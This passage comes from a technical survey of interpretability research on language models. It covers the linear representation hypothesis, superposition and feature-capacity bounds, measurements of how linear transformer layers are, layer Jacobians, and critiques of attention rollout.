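These theorems assume parallel differences and derive the rest, so they don't explain why the differences should be parallel. Parallelism is more robust than perpendicularity, because the matrix $A$ can change angles but keeps parallel vectors parallel. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes an "all-or-none" theorem that, under certain conditions, such linear properties hold either in every model with the same output distribution or in none. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If two models related by any invertible $A$ count as the same, parallel differences can be a property of the model, but right angles between concepts cannot.

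### Why training might produce directions

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to explain the parallel differences. In their simplified model of language, a set of binary concepts determines the next token, and each combination of values gives a different token. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender, so "king" and "queen" both remain possible.

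One way parallel differences can arise is through matching odds. Suppose the model gives the same odds of male to female in every context that leaves gender open, whatever the other concepts. Each difference between the vectors of a male word and its female counterpart then has the same inner product with every such context vector, so all the differences have the same projection onto the space those contexts span. This works if the concepts are independent, but in real language they often aren't. For example, the odds of a female name are different after "The nurse was called" and "The general was called".

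The other route is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its error. If a context settles gender as female, every male word should have a probability of zero, which a softmax can approach but never reach. Training therefore keeps lengthening the difference between the vectors for "queen" and "king", and the direction of that difference converges to the one that separates female contexts from male contexts by the widest margin. The difference between "woman" and "man" converges to the same direction because the same contexts apply to both pairs.

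The proof covers one concept at a time, uses a simplified exponential loss, and either holds the context vectors fixed or, in a version that also trains them, starts from perpendicular vectors of equal length. In simulations without these restrictions, with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 0.997, where 1 means parallel. Those simulations had as many dimensions as concepts, but Jiang and colleagues report that linearity remained reasonable with fewer dimensions. In Llama 2 7B, the average difference between French and Spanish contexts aligned best with the word directions for similar concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations.

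On this account, linear structure comes from the training objective and would appear in other architectures too. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue instead that the architecture requires it. The unembedding is a matrix, and so is the part of each attention head that copies information between tokens. They prove that if such a matrix can decode a feature, the part of the residual stream relevant to that feature must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context.

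The proof assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so there is a vector $w$ such that $w \cdot h$ depends only on the feature's value. If two contexts have the same value, their vectors $h$ have the same product with $w$ and can differ only at right angles to it. The proof is valid but close to circular, because the definition of the feature already includes linear decodability. The theorem doesn't establish which features a model will make decodable, or that it will make any. It also assumes that attention reads the residual stream without normalization, and it doesn't cover the nonlinear computation of attention weights.

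In one experiment, researchers trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same vectors reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded as well. So a model with a nonlinear output layer doesn't need linearly decodable answers. This supports the idea that a linear output layer encourages such answers at the end of the network, but in an ordinary transformer, MLPs, which are nonlinear, also read the representations in every layer before that.

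### The last layer and the right angles

The results of Park and colleagues and of Jiang and colleagues apply only to the vector that enters the unembedding, because both begin from the softmax over $\lambda \cdot \gamma$. Park and colleagues say that they do not address intermediate layers. Yet experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues cite work on truthfulness, refusal and other traits in which probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Several of the non-linear features in their survey come from the last layer. The theory therefore applies where the evidence for linearity is weakest, a mismatch that Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

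Training data may matter as much as the objective in determining whether a model represents a relation linearly. Lee and colleagues describe experiments by Merullo and others in which a linear map could recover a country's capital but not a company's chief executive. The map worked for relations whose subjects and objects often appeared together in the training text. That difference does not follow from either the softmax argument or the architectural one.

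A separate objection is that the right angles between concepts could arise regardless of what the concepts mean. Two random directions in $d$ dimensions have an average cosine similarity of zero, with a typical deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 in Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions. The causal inner product pushes vectors further apart, because multiplying by $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$ evens out the spread of the vocabulary in all directions. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, applied the same procedure to concepts that should not be perpendicular. Words for joy came out nearly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point in opposite directions. Made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", gave the same pattern, and so did an untrained, random unembedding matrix.

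Their main target was *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that extends the theory to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal". It represents a category as a polytope, a solid whose corners are the category's members. The nonsense categories also formed polytopes.

The objection does not weaken the evidence for shared directions, since Park and colleagues compared their word pairs with random pairs. But it means that finding two unrelated concepts to be perpendicular has little value. Departures from a right angle are more informative. In the original 27 concepts, the verb concepts overlapped with one another, and so did the language-pair concepts, a grouping that chance would not produce.

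### Three features in two dimensions

If unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular by default, a model can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided the small overlaps between directions don't cause too much error. This is called superposition. The smallest useful example has three features in a plane, with unit vectors $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ at 120° to each other. Each vector's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5. The residual stream is the sum of the vectors for the active features, and a linear readout takes the dot product of the stream with each $u_i$.

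| Active features | Linear readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the linear readings of the other two are −0.5 instead of zero, an error known as interference. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes this error and recovers the feature exactly. When two features are active, the ReLU's output still shows which two they are, but each reads at half strength. When all three are active, their vectors cancel and the stream is the same as when none are active, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases.

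The stream stores the features linearly, as $z_1 u_1 + z_2 u_2 + z_3 u_3$, where each $z_i$ is the strength of a feature. But no choice of probe vector can read one feature without interference from at least one of the others. Because $u_1 + u_2 + u_3 = 0$, the responses of any linear reading to the three features sum to zero. A reading that responds to feature 1 by exactly 1 must therefore respond to at least one of the others by −0.5 or less.

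Whether the arrangement is worth using depends on how often features occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently, about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active half the time, the share is 57%. *Toy Models of Superposition* trained small networks to compress many features into a few dimensions and reconstruct them with a ReLU. When features were common, the networks represented the most important ones along perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, arranged in triangles like this one and other regular shapes. Networks without the ReLU did not use superposition.

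### How many features fit

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate two claims that writers often merge. Linear representation means that the stream is $Az$, where $z$ lists the strengths of $m$ features and the columns of $A$ are their directions. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector whose product with the stream gives the feature's strength to within $\varepsilon$. They then ask how many dimensions $d$ the stream needs if at most $k$ features are active at once.

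If any decoder is allowed, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough to recover $k$ active features out of $m$, a result from the older field of compressed sensing. Of all the feature combinations that would produce the observed stream, the decoder picks the one whose strengths have the smallest sum of absolute values. For linear probes, Garg and colleagues prove that about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough and that at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k} \log \frac{m}{k}$ are necessary. Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions a general decoder needs, but roughly quadruples the dimensions linear probes need.

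Random directions give the upper bound on the number of dimensions needed. If no two directions have a dot product larger than $\varepsilon/k$, then $k$ active features add at most $\varepsilon$ of interference to any reading. Random vectors meet that condition once the dimension $d$ is around $4k^2 \ln(m)/\varepsilon^2$, where $m$ is the number of features. A million features, with ten active at once and interference of at most 0.5, need about 22,000 dimensions by this formula.

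Garg and colleagues prove the lower bound by showing that if $d$ is too small, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than $\varepsilon/k$. There are then so many such pairs that some feature must receive this much interference from each of at least $2k$ others. At least $k$ of those shift its reading in the same direction, so activating those $k$ together makes the error larger than $\varepsilon$.

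Both bounds cover even the worst combination of features. On a typical input, interference from random directions partly cancels, so it grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $k$. A hundred active features in 4,096 dimensions would typically disturb a reading by about $\sqrt{100/4096} \approx 0.16$. Real models could therefore hold more features than the bounds allow, if they can tolerate occasional large errors.

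Adding a bias and a ReLU does not improve the scaling, even though the ReLU helped so much in the triangle example. A ReLU output is positive exactly when the linear reading beneath it exceeds a threshold, so the ReLU can reduce the error in the value of a feature that the threshold already detects, but it cannot detect a feature that the threshold misses. Compressed sensing needs fewer dimensions because it recovers all the features jointly, which takes more than a single linear reading followed by a ReLU.

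Each probe vector has to be nearly perpendicular to the directions of the other features, but the feature directions don't have to be nearly perpendicular to each other. For example, "cat" could have the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (1, 1), which are 45° apart. The probes (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" read both features without error. Garg and colleagues prove that even large sets of features can have almost parallel directions and still be readable, although the vectors must then be longer. So the angle between two feature directions is weak evidence about whether a model confuses the features.

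Superposition is therefore compatible with linear encoding, which concerns only how features are stored, but it rules out exact linear readout of every feature, because no matrix can recover $m$ independent numbers from fewer than $m$ dimensions. Linear readout is also possible without linear encoding. If a model stored a number $z$ as $(z, z^2)$, a linear probe could read $z$ perfectly from the first coordinate, even though the stream is not a linear function of $z$. A probe's success or failure alone therefore does not show whether the storage is linear. The condition that Lee and colleagues propose for a linearly represented feature tests only the readout.

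### Computing with features in superposition

Because a model computes with its features as well as storing them, interference can build up from layer to layer. In the triangle, two active features each read as 0.5 after the ReLU. If a layer uses these values to write a new pair of features in another triangle, the new features each read as 0.25, and a third pair written the same way would each read as 0.125. A residual stream helps by keeping the original features available, but everything the model derives from a noisy reading still contains that reading's error.

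One remedy is to restore each reading $r$ to a clean value before using it:

$$4\max(0,\, r - 0.25) - 4\max(0,\, r - 0.5).$$

This gives 1 for any reading of 0.5 or more and 0 for any reading of 0.25 or less, so it turns both 1 and 0.5 into 1 and removes all the negative interference. But it only works for features that are either on or off, because a feature active at half strength would also come out as 1.

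The correction above takes two neurons per feature, so a model with far more features than neurons doesn't have enough neurons for it. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), showed how features can share neurons. They constructed networks of width $d$ that imitate logical circuits of width roughly $d^{1.5}$, as long as few of the circuit's values are on at once. Layers devoted to error correction keep the noise small even when these networks are deep. The networks still compute with far fewer features than a stream can store, since for a fixed $k$ storage grows exponentially with $d$. Garg and colleagues describe a related limit, which is that a layer can apply only as many linear probes as it has neurons, however many features the stream holds.

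These networks were constructed rather than trained, and trained models may work differently, but any correction of this kind has to be nonlinear. In the formula above, changing a reading from 1 to 0.9 has no effect, while changing it from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the output by 0.4. The need for correction could therefore lead a model that computes in superposition to violate linear propagation even if its encoding is perfectly linear. Researchers can look for this in a trained model by making small changes to its residual stream and checking for regions where they have little or no effect.

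## Measurements of how linear trained layers are

An MLP that corrects interference must be nonlinear somewhere, but it could still be close to linear on most text. Researchers can check by recording a layer's inputs and outputs for thousands of tokens, fitting one matrix to all the pairs, and measuring how much of the output the matrix fails to predict. This is a stricter test than Golden's, which allows a different matrix for every input.

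### The score of 0.99

The best-known measurement is the one that Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, made on GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models. They recorded the residual stream before a layer ($X$) and after it ($Y$), with one row per token. They subtracted the mean of each column, scaled both matrices to a total length of 1, and computed

$$\text{linearity score} = 1 - \min_A \|\tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y}\|^2,$$

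where $A$ can be any matrix. This is the R² of the best linear map, pooled over all dimensions of the stream. The scores were close to 1 in every model, and the headline figure was 0.99.

The figure is misleading because $Y$ already contains $X$. Suppose the stream has norm 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular update of norm 1. The new stream has a squared norm of 101. The identity matrix copies the old stream and misses only the update, so it scores $1 - 1/101 = 0.990$, even if the update is random noise. A map that also predicted half of the update's variance would score 0.995. Predicting the layer's own computation can therefore raise the score only from 0.990 to 1.

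A stream reaches this point simply by accumulating updates. The sum of 100 perpendicular vectors of length 1 has norm 10, so a 50-layer model whose 100 sublayers added unrelated vectors of equal size would match the example by its last layers. Real updates are often close to perpendicular too, as *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reports for the middle layers.

When Razzhigaev and colleagues subtracted the incoming stream and scored only what the layer had added, linearity fell significantly. They partly attributed the high scores to the small size of the updates. One of their training experiments also shows that similarity between layers is different from linearity. When they trained small models with a penalty that pushed the streams of successive layers to point the same way, the layers became less linear. For a model with 650 million parameters, the average score on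 the SuperGLUE language tests rose from 43.3 to 46.1.

*MLLM-Microscope* (Mussabayev and Mussabayev, 2026) applied the score to two models that process images as well as text, and found almost perfect linearity. But it fitted only 1,563 text tokens in 4,096 dimensions. With fewer tokens than dimensions, some matrix will normally reproduce the outputs exactly, even after random shuffling. The paper's second score, which is meant to exclude the incoming stream, compares the map's output with the difference between the two scaled streams. That difference is tiny when the streams are alike, so a matrix of zeros also scores close to 1.

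### How much each layer adds

The copying problem is worse in late layers because they change the residual stream less than early layers do. Csordás and colleagues divided the norm of each layer's output by the norm of the stream it joins, using Llama 3.1 70B and ten school mathematics problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, most steeply for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

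Their explanation starts from normalization, which gives every sublayer an input of standard size. As a result, all the writes are about equally large at the start of training, while the stream they are added to grows with each layer. Training could compensate by enlarging the weights of later layers, but weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) makes the same argument and concludes that the additive stream itself biases models towards weak late layers.

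Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a single layer in the second half of the network barely changed what later layers added to the residual stream, but made the final predictions worse by about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) summarized the similarity between all of a model's layers in a single score. The score equals the number of layers if their streams are unrelated, and 1 if all the streams are the same up to rotation and scaling. Perpendicular updates of equal size always give a score below 2. For the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the trained model scored about 1.5 and a copy with random weights about 1.1. For OLMo-2-7B, both scores were about 1.2. Similarity between streams at successive layers therefore comes mostly from accumulation, and is poor evidence that training has made the layers linear.

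### Fits to single MLPs

A more informative test fits a linear map only to what a layer adds to the residual stream. *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022), an early example, decomposed the vectors of BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Linear fits to BERT's MLP contributions left 30 to 60% of the variance unexplained.

Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, measured how well an affine map approximates each MLP in three small models, all with 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. For each MLP, Whipp recorded inputs and outputs on at least 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, fitted the best affine map from input to output on 80% of the tokens, and computed R² on the other 20%.

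| Layer | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 11 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The values change sharply between neighbouring layers, and layers aren't reliably linear at any depth. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m both use the GeLU activation function, yet their profiles are very different, so the activation function doesn't determine how linear an MLP is. The choice of text matters little. When Whipp repeated the fits on *Moby-Dick* and on a book of mathematical puzzles, the profiles correlated with the originals at 0.95 or higher.

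Fitting a linear map by gradient descent can make a nearly linear MLP look strongly nonlinear if training stops too early. Whipp trained a linear layer this way to approximate GPT-2's second MLP, and it reached an R² of about 0.25 after 3,000 steps, whereas solving for the map exactly gave 0.95. Ordinary training takes about 50,000 steps to find the best map because GPT-2's activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

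Whipp also tested whether the linear maps missed some of the MLPs' behavior because the MLPs multiply pairs of inputs, as when a feature counts only if another is present. Adding a bilinear term, which represents such products, raised R² by less than 0.01 for the median MLP and by at most 0.13, and the gain was no larger for the less linear MLPs. The term could represent only 16 products, so this doesn't rule out multiplication on a larger scale.

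### Replacing layers with linear maps

R² weights all variance equally, but a model's predictions may depend on only some of it. To measure the effect on predictions, researchers replace the original component with the fitted map and run the model. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) did this for one MLP at a time in six models, using maps fitted on 10,000 tokens.

| Model | Perplexity increase, cheapest MLP | Perplexity increase, costliest MLP |
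|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 8.6% | 117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 3.1% | 28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 7.4% | 31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.9% | 513.2% |

The GPT-2 Medium figures leave out the first layer, and Balogh tested only five or six layers in each of the three smaller Pythia models. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing most of the middle layers raised perplexity by between 1.6% and 3.5%, and replacing the last layer raised it the most. In Pythia-2.8B, replacing the first layer had the largest effect, making perplexity about six times as high. Balogh suggests that Pythia's MLPs do more nonlinear computation because they run in parallel with attention instead of after it, but the two model families also differ in other ways, and no experiment isolated the effect of this difference.

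Balogh goes further and calls some middle-layer MLPs in GPT-2 Medium "actively harmful", because replacing four of them with linear maps and then training the rest of the model on Wikipedia text brought perplexity on such text 10.2% below the original model's. But a control model that kept all its MLPs and had ordinary further training improved by 14.8%, and a version that learned to mix the linear maps with the original MLPs improved by 17.3%. The experiment therefore supports using less nonlinearity in those layers, but not the claim that the original MLPs did harm. On LAMBADA's passages of fiction, the model with four linear replacements was 38.6% worse than the original.

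Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, fitted linear maps to complete layers, attention and MLP together, after subtracting the incoming stream. Salfati works at fraQtl AI Research, a model-compression firm that could use simpler replacements for layers. In Mistral 7B, R² was 0.17 at the first layer, 0.45 at the sixth, 0.58 at the sixteenth and 0.93 at the last. Small updates can't explain this rise, because the fit covers only the updates. Salfati appears to have scored the maps on the same 8,192 tokens used to fit them, which is only two tokens per input dimension. A penalty on large weights limits the overfitting, but the true R² values are probably somewhat lower.

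Replacing Mistral's last layer with a linear map raised perplexity by 1.71, from about 11, and the map had 34 times fewer parameters than the layer. Replacing several layers failed, with the R² of each new fit falling from 0.94 to 0.60 over five successive replacements and perplexity rising by 151. (Salfati doesn't say whether this test used Mistral or GPT-2.) Each map's error stays in the residual stream, so later layers receive inputs unlike those in the original model. A layer can therefore be close to linear on its usual inputs but much less so after earlier layers change.

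### Why the figures for GPT-2 disagree

GPT-2 appears in all four studies, and the results seem to contradict one another.

| Study | What the linear map predicts | Measure | Result for GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Razzhigaev and colleagues | The whole stream after a layer | Share of variance | Close to 1 |
| Salfati | Everything the layer adds | Share of variance | About 0.95 at every depth |
| Whipp | The MLP's write | Share of variance | 0.22 to 0.996 |
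| Balogh | The MLP's write | Perplexity | Mostly 1.6 to 3.5% worse (Medium) |

The first result includes the copied stream, so it is almost certain to be high. The difference between Salfati and Whipp is harder to explain, since both removed the incoming stream and tested the smallest GPT-2. One might even expect complete layers to be less linear than MLPs alone, because attention brings in information from other tokens, which a map whose only input is the current token's vector can't predict.

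The likely reason is that a few dimensions account for most of the variance. Salfati found that after GPT-2's fourth layer, 2 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions account for 90% of it. Salfati's maps also predict only the output directions that together account for 95% of the variance in what the layer adds, which limits R² to about 0.95. GPT-2's R² is about 0.95 at every depth, so the maps predict those directions almost perfectly.

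If one coordinate of the output has a variance of 10,000 and the other 767 have a variance of 1 each, a map that predicts the first perfectly and the others not at all has an overall R² of 0.93. The same effect appeared in Whipp's highest-scoring layer, GPT-2's third MLP, which had an overall R² of 0.996 but a median R² of only 0.16 across individual coordinates. The first MLP of Pythia-160m had a slightly lower overall R², 0.92, but a median of 0.89, so most of its coordinates are close to linear.

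A single token can dominate in the same way. Gahtan and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the norm of the residual stream at the first position reaches about 310 times its usual value. In a 256-token passage, that vector would account for more than 99% of the total squared norm, so a fit pooled over all tokens could score very well just by predicting it accurately.

Balogh's result differs because perplexity doesn't follow variance closely. Salfati tested this by keeping only the highest-variance directions of GPT-2's residual stream in the middle layers. Keeping eight directions preserved about 95% of the variance but raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. Keeping 256 preserved about 99.9%, but perplexity was still 145, so the model depended on the discarded directions even though they varied little.

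Whipp's results show that R² is an unreliable guide to how much replacing an MLP with a linear map harms a model's predictions. In llama-160m, the map for the first MLP had an R² of 0.96, but replacing the MLP with it raised perplexity by 76, from about 41. In two layers of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, R² was only 0.04 to 0.07, but the replacements added just 2.9 to 5.1 to a perplexity of 19.8. A low R² therefore doesn't show that an MLP's nonlinear part is important to the average prediction. Balogh's finding that replacements in GPT-2 Medium did little harm is compatible with MLPs that a linear map fits badly.

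### Layer Jacobians

A fitted matrix averages over many inputs, whereas a Jacobian describes a layer near one input. In a linear layer, the Jacobian is the same for every input.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared individual Jacobians with their average in four open models, measuring from the middle of the network to its output. The average's 100 largest singular values, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions, did not resemble those of the individual Jacobians. No single matrix therefore describes how the second half of these networks responds to small changes. The average can differ this much because individual Jacobians can cancel out. For example, if one input's Jacobian rotates a plane by 90° and another's rotates it by −90°, both preserve the length of every vector in the plane, but their average sends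 every vector to zero.

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed Jacobians one layer at a time for Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 passages of Wikipedia text. Each Jacobian has the form $J = I + R$, where the identity $I$ passes a small change in the stream along unaltered and $R$ is the layer's response to that change. In Llama, the size of $R$ relative to $J$ fell from 0.96 in early layers to 0.52 in late ones. Late layers thus respond less to small changes in the stream, and they also add less to the stream.

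The Jacobians of early layers mostly redirect a change in the input, while those of late layers come closer to stretching or shrinking it without changing its direction. A direction may therefore not keep its meaning through an early layer, which matters for shared coordinates as well as linearity. Fernando and Guitchounts also emphasize that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, a sign of rotation. That figure alone is weak evidence of learned structure, since a random matrix of this size would have nearly the same share.

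Chaining the layers together shows how the whole network transforms a small change. In Llama, the effect at the output was concentrated in about 7 directions out of 4,096. This narrowing comes from training. In OLMo 3 7B, the equivalent number fell from about 326 with random weights to 42 at the end of pretraining.

Two choices limit these results. The eigenvalues and the comparison of directions come from Jacobians averaged over the 1,000 passages, and the average may not resemble the Jacobian for any single passage. Fernando and Guitchounts also computed each Jacobian as if the token were alone in its context. A lone token always attends fully to itself, so the attention pattern can't change, and the measurement leaves out one of the layer's main nonlinear steps.

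### Rare contexts

Even a linear fit that is good across most dimensions can miss the cases where the nonlinearity matters. Suppose an MLP writes $3x$ along one direction, where $x$ has a variance of 1, and in 1% of contexts also writes a vector of length 3 along another direction. The regular write has a variance of 9 and the occasional write about 0.09. A linear map that captures only the regular write has an R² of 0.99, but the write it misses is as large as a typical regular one when it occurs.

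Razzhigaev and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained models. In some layers of OPT-1.3B, a few tokens had much larger errors than the rest, and they suggested that rare, strongly nonlinear events greatly influence the model's behaviour. Balogh measured how replacing the MLP in the thirteenth layer of GPT-2 Medium affected predictions. The loss rose by only 0.003 for the median token, but by at least 0.45 for the worst 5% of tokens, which cuts the probability of the correct next token by at least 36%.

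These contexts are rare, but the words in them may be common. Balogh tried to predict how much worse the linear map would do than the MLP from 13 properties of each token, including its frequency and part of speech, and they explained at most 1.3% of the variance. In one set of Wikipedia articles, 221 tokens seemed to need the MLP. In another set, 149 of them appeared often enough to test again, but only 47 still met the threshold, and for 40 the linear map did better than the MLP. A list of exceptions therefore can't make a linear approximation safe. A classifier given the MLP's full input was only slightly better than chance at picking out the difficult cases.

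All these fits also describe only the streams that ordinary text produces. For the MLP that writes $\max(0, x - 1)$, a map that always predicts zero fits perfectly if $x$ never exceeds 1 in the sample, but fails if an intervention raises $x$ above 1.

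## Attention rollout

A linear fit to one layer shows how that layer transforms a vector, but not which input tokens contributed to it. After a few layers, every position contains information from many tokens, so a head that attends to position 2 is no longer attending only to the second token. Attention rollout is a method for estimating each input token's share, and it works only if influence passes linearly from position to position.

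### The method and its first tests

The method comes from Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. It starts from the attention patterns of a single run. At each layer $l$, average the patterns of all heads into one matrix $W_l$, whose row $i$ lists how much token $i$ attends to each token. Then mix in the identity matrix to represent the residual connection, and multiply through the layers:

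$$\hat{A}_l = 0.5\,W_l + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}_L\,\hat{A}_{L-1} \cdots \hat{A}_1 .$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the sum, over every path from input token $j$ to position $i$, of the product of the weights along that path. Each row of $R$ sums to 1, so one can read its entries as shares.

If attention copied vectors unchanged, a layer would turn the streams $X$ into $X + W_l X = (I + W_l)X$. Multiplying $I + W_l$ by 0.5 makes its rows sum to 1 again. Rollout is therefore exact for a hypothetical transformer with this kind of attention and no MLPs or normalization.

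To test it, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", for example, the model should use "key" and ignore "cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, ranked the words by how much this changed the probability of the right answer, and compared that ranking with the one from attention. They also compared attention with the size of the model's gradients. The table gives average rank correlations over 2,000 sentences, where 1 means identical rankings. Attention flow, their alternative to rollout, treats attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest possible flow.

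| Compared with | Raw attention, layer 1 | Raw attention, layer 6 | Rollout, layer 6 | Attention flow, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing words | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Rollout clearly beats the last layer's raw attention but only slightly beats the first layer's, where positions still correspond to words. On DistilBERT, a pretrained model adapted to classify sentiment, the correlation with gradients was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so neither was of much use.

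### Two tokens and two layers

Suppose the first token attends only to itself. The second token splits its attention (0.8, 0.2) between the first token and itself in layer 1, and (0.5, 0.5) in layer 2. Then

$$\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}_2\hat{A}_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.55 & 0.45 \end{pmatrix}.$$

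Rollout attributes 55% of the second token's final state to the first token. This is the sum of the 30% (0.4 × 0.75) that moved in layer 1 and the 25% that moved in layer 2.

The vector a head copies also depends on $W_V$ and $W_O$, so a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute almost nothing to the output. Suppose the two embeddings have equal length, and attention copies the second token's vector in full but shrinks the first token's to 1% of its length. After two layers, the second position holds 1.8 units of its own embedding and 0.013 units of the first token's, so the first token's share is 0.7%. Rollout still gives 55% because the attention patterns haven't changed.

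Rollout also favours early tokens in models that generate text, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself. If the second token split its attention equally between itself and the first in each of 12 layers, rollout would attribute 97% of the second token's output to the first. Abnar and Zuidema tested only models without this restriction, and warned that rollout would favour early tokens in models with it unless the bias was corrected.

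*Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) computed rollout for six language models, including Qwen2 1.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. Rollout concentrated the weight on a few unimportant tokens and gave patterns for different sentences that were hard to tell apart. Three of the six models let tokens attend in both directions, so restricting attention to earlier tokens can't be the only cause.

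### Restoring what the product leaves out

As *LIG* (2026) notes, rollout depends on attention weights alone, ignoring value vectors, MLPs and normalization. It gives the residual branch a weight of one half in every layer. All its entries are positive, so it can't represent one token cancelling another's contribution. It also treats the recorded attention patterns as fixed.

The value vectors are the easiest to restore. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) replaces the attention weight with the length of the vector that attention adds, which is the weight times the length of the transformed value vector. In BERT, the two measures differ most for the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. It receives very large attention weights, but the heads that attend to it most tend to give it the shortest value vectors (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes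 little. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. Near-zero value vectors like the one in the example are thus common in BERT, at least for separators and punctuation.

The correction also made attention more accurate in word alignment, where the right answers were known. In a German–English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues matched each English word first to the German word with the most attention, then to the one with the longest added vector. The second method reduced the alignment error in the best layer from 47.7% to 41.4%. When they matched German words to the English word the model had just read, instead of the one it was about to write, the second method reduced the error from 29.8% to 25.0%.

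*Explaining RhythmFormer* (2026) applied a similar correction to rollout itself, in a model that estimates a person's pulse from video. The correction weights each token by how much the value matrix stretches or shrinks it. This raised the median share of attribution on skin from 0.57 to 0.68, and the share rose in all 141 clips. A person would expect to find the pulse signal in skin, but that doesn't prove the model uses it.

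The assumed residual weight turned out to be a larger error. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021), the same group split the output of each attention sublayer, including the residual connection and LayerNorm, into one vector per input token, which can be done exactly for a recorded run. At each position, they added up the vectors from other tokens and measured the length of that sum as a percentage of its length plus the length of the token's own vector.

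| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a residual weight of one half (rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Value vectors and the actual residual | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Value vectors, the actual residual and LayerNorm | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout therefore overstates the mixing in a typical layer by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and the error compounds with depth. If all 12 layers of BERT-base had the average ratio, the path on which a token's information never leaves its own position would carry 0.03% of the final state by rollout's figures, but 8% by the corrected ones.

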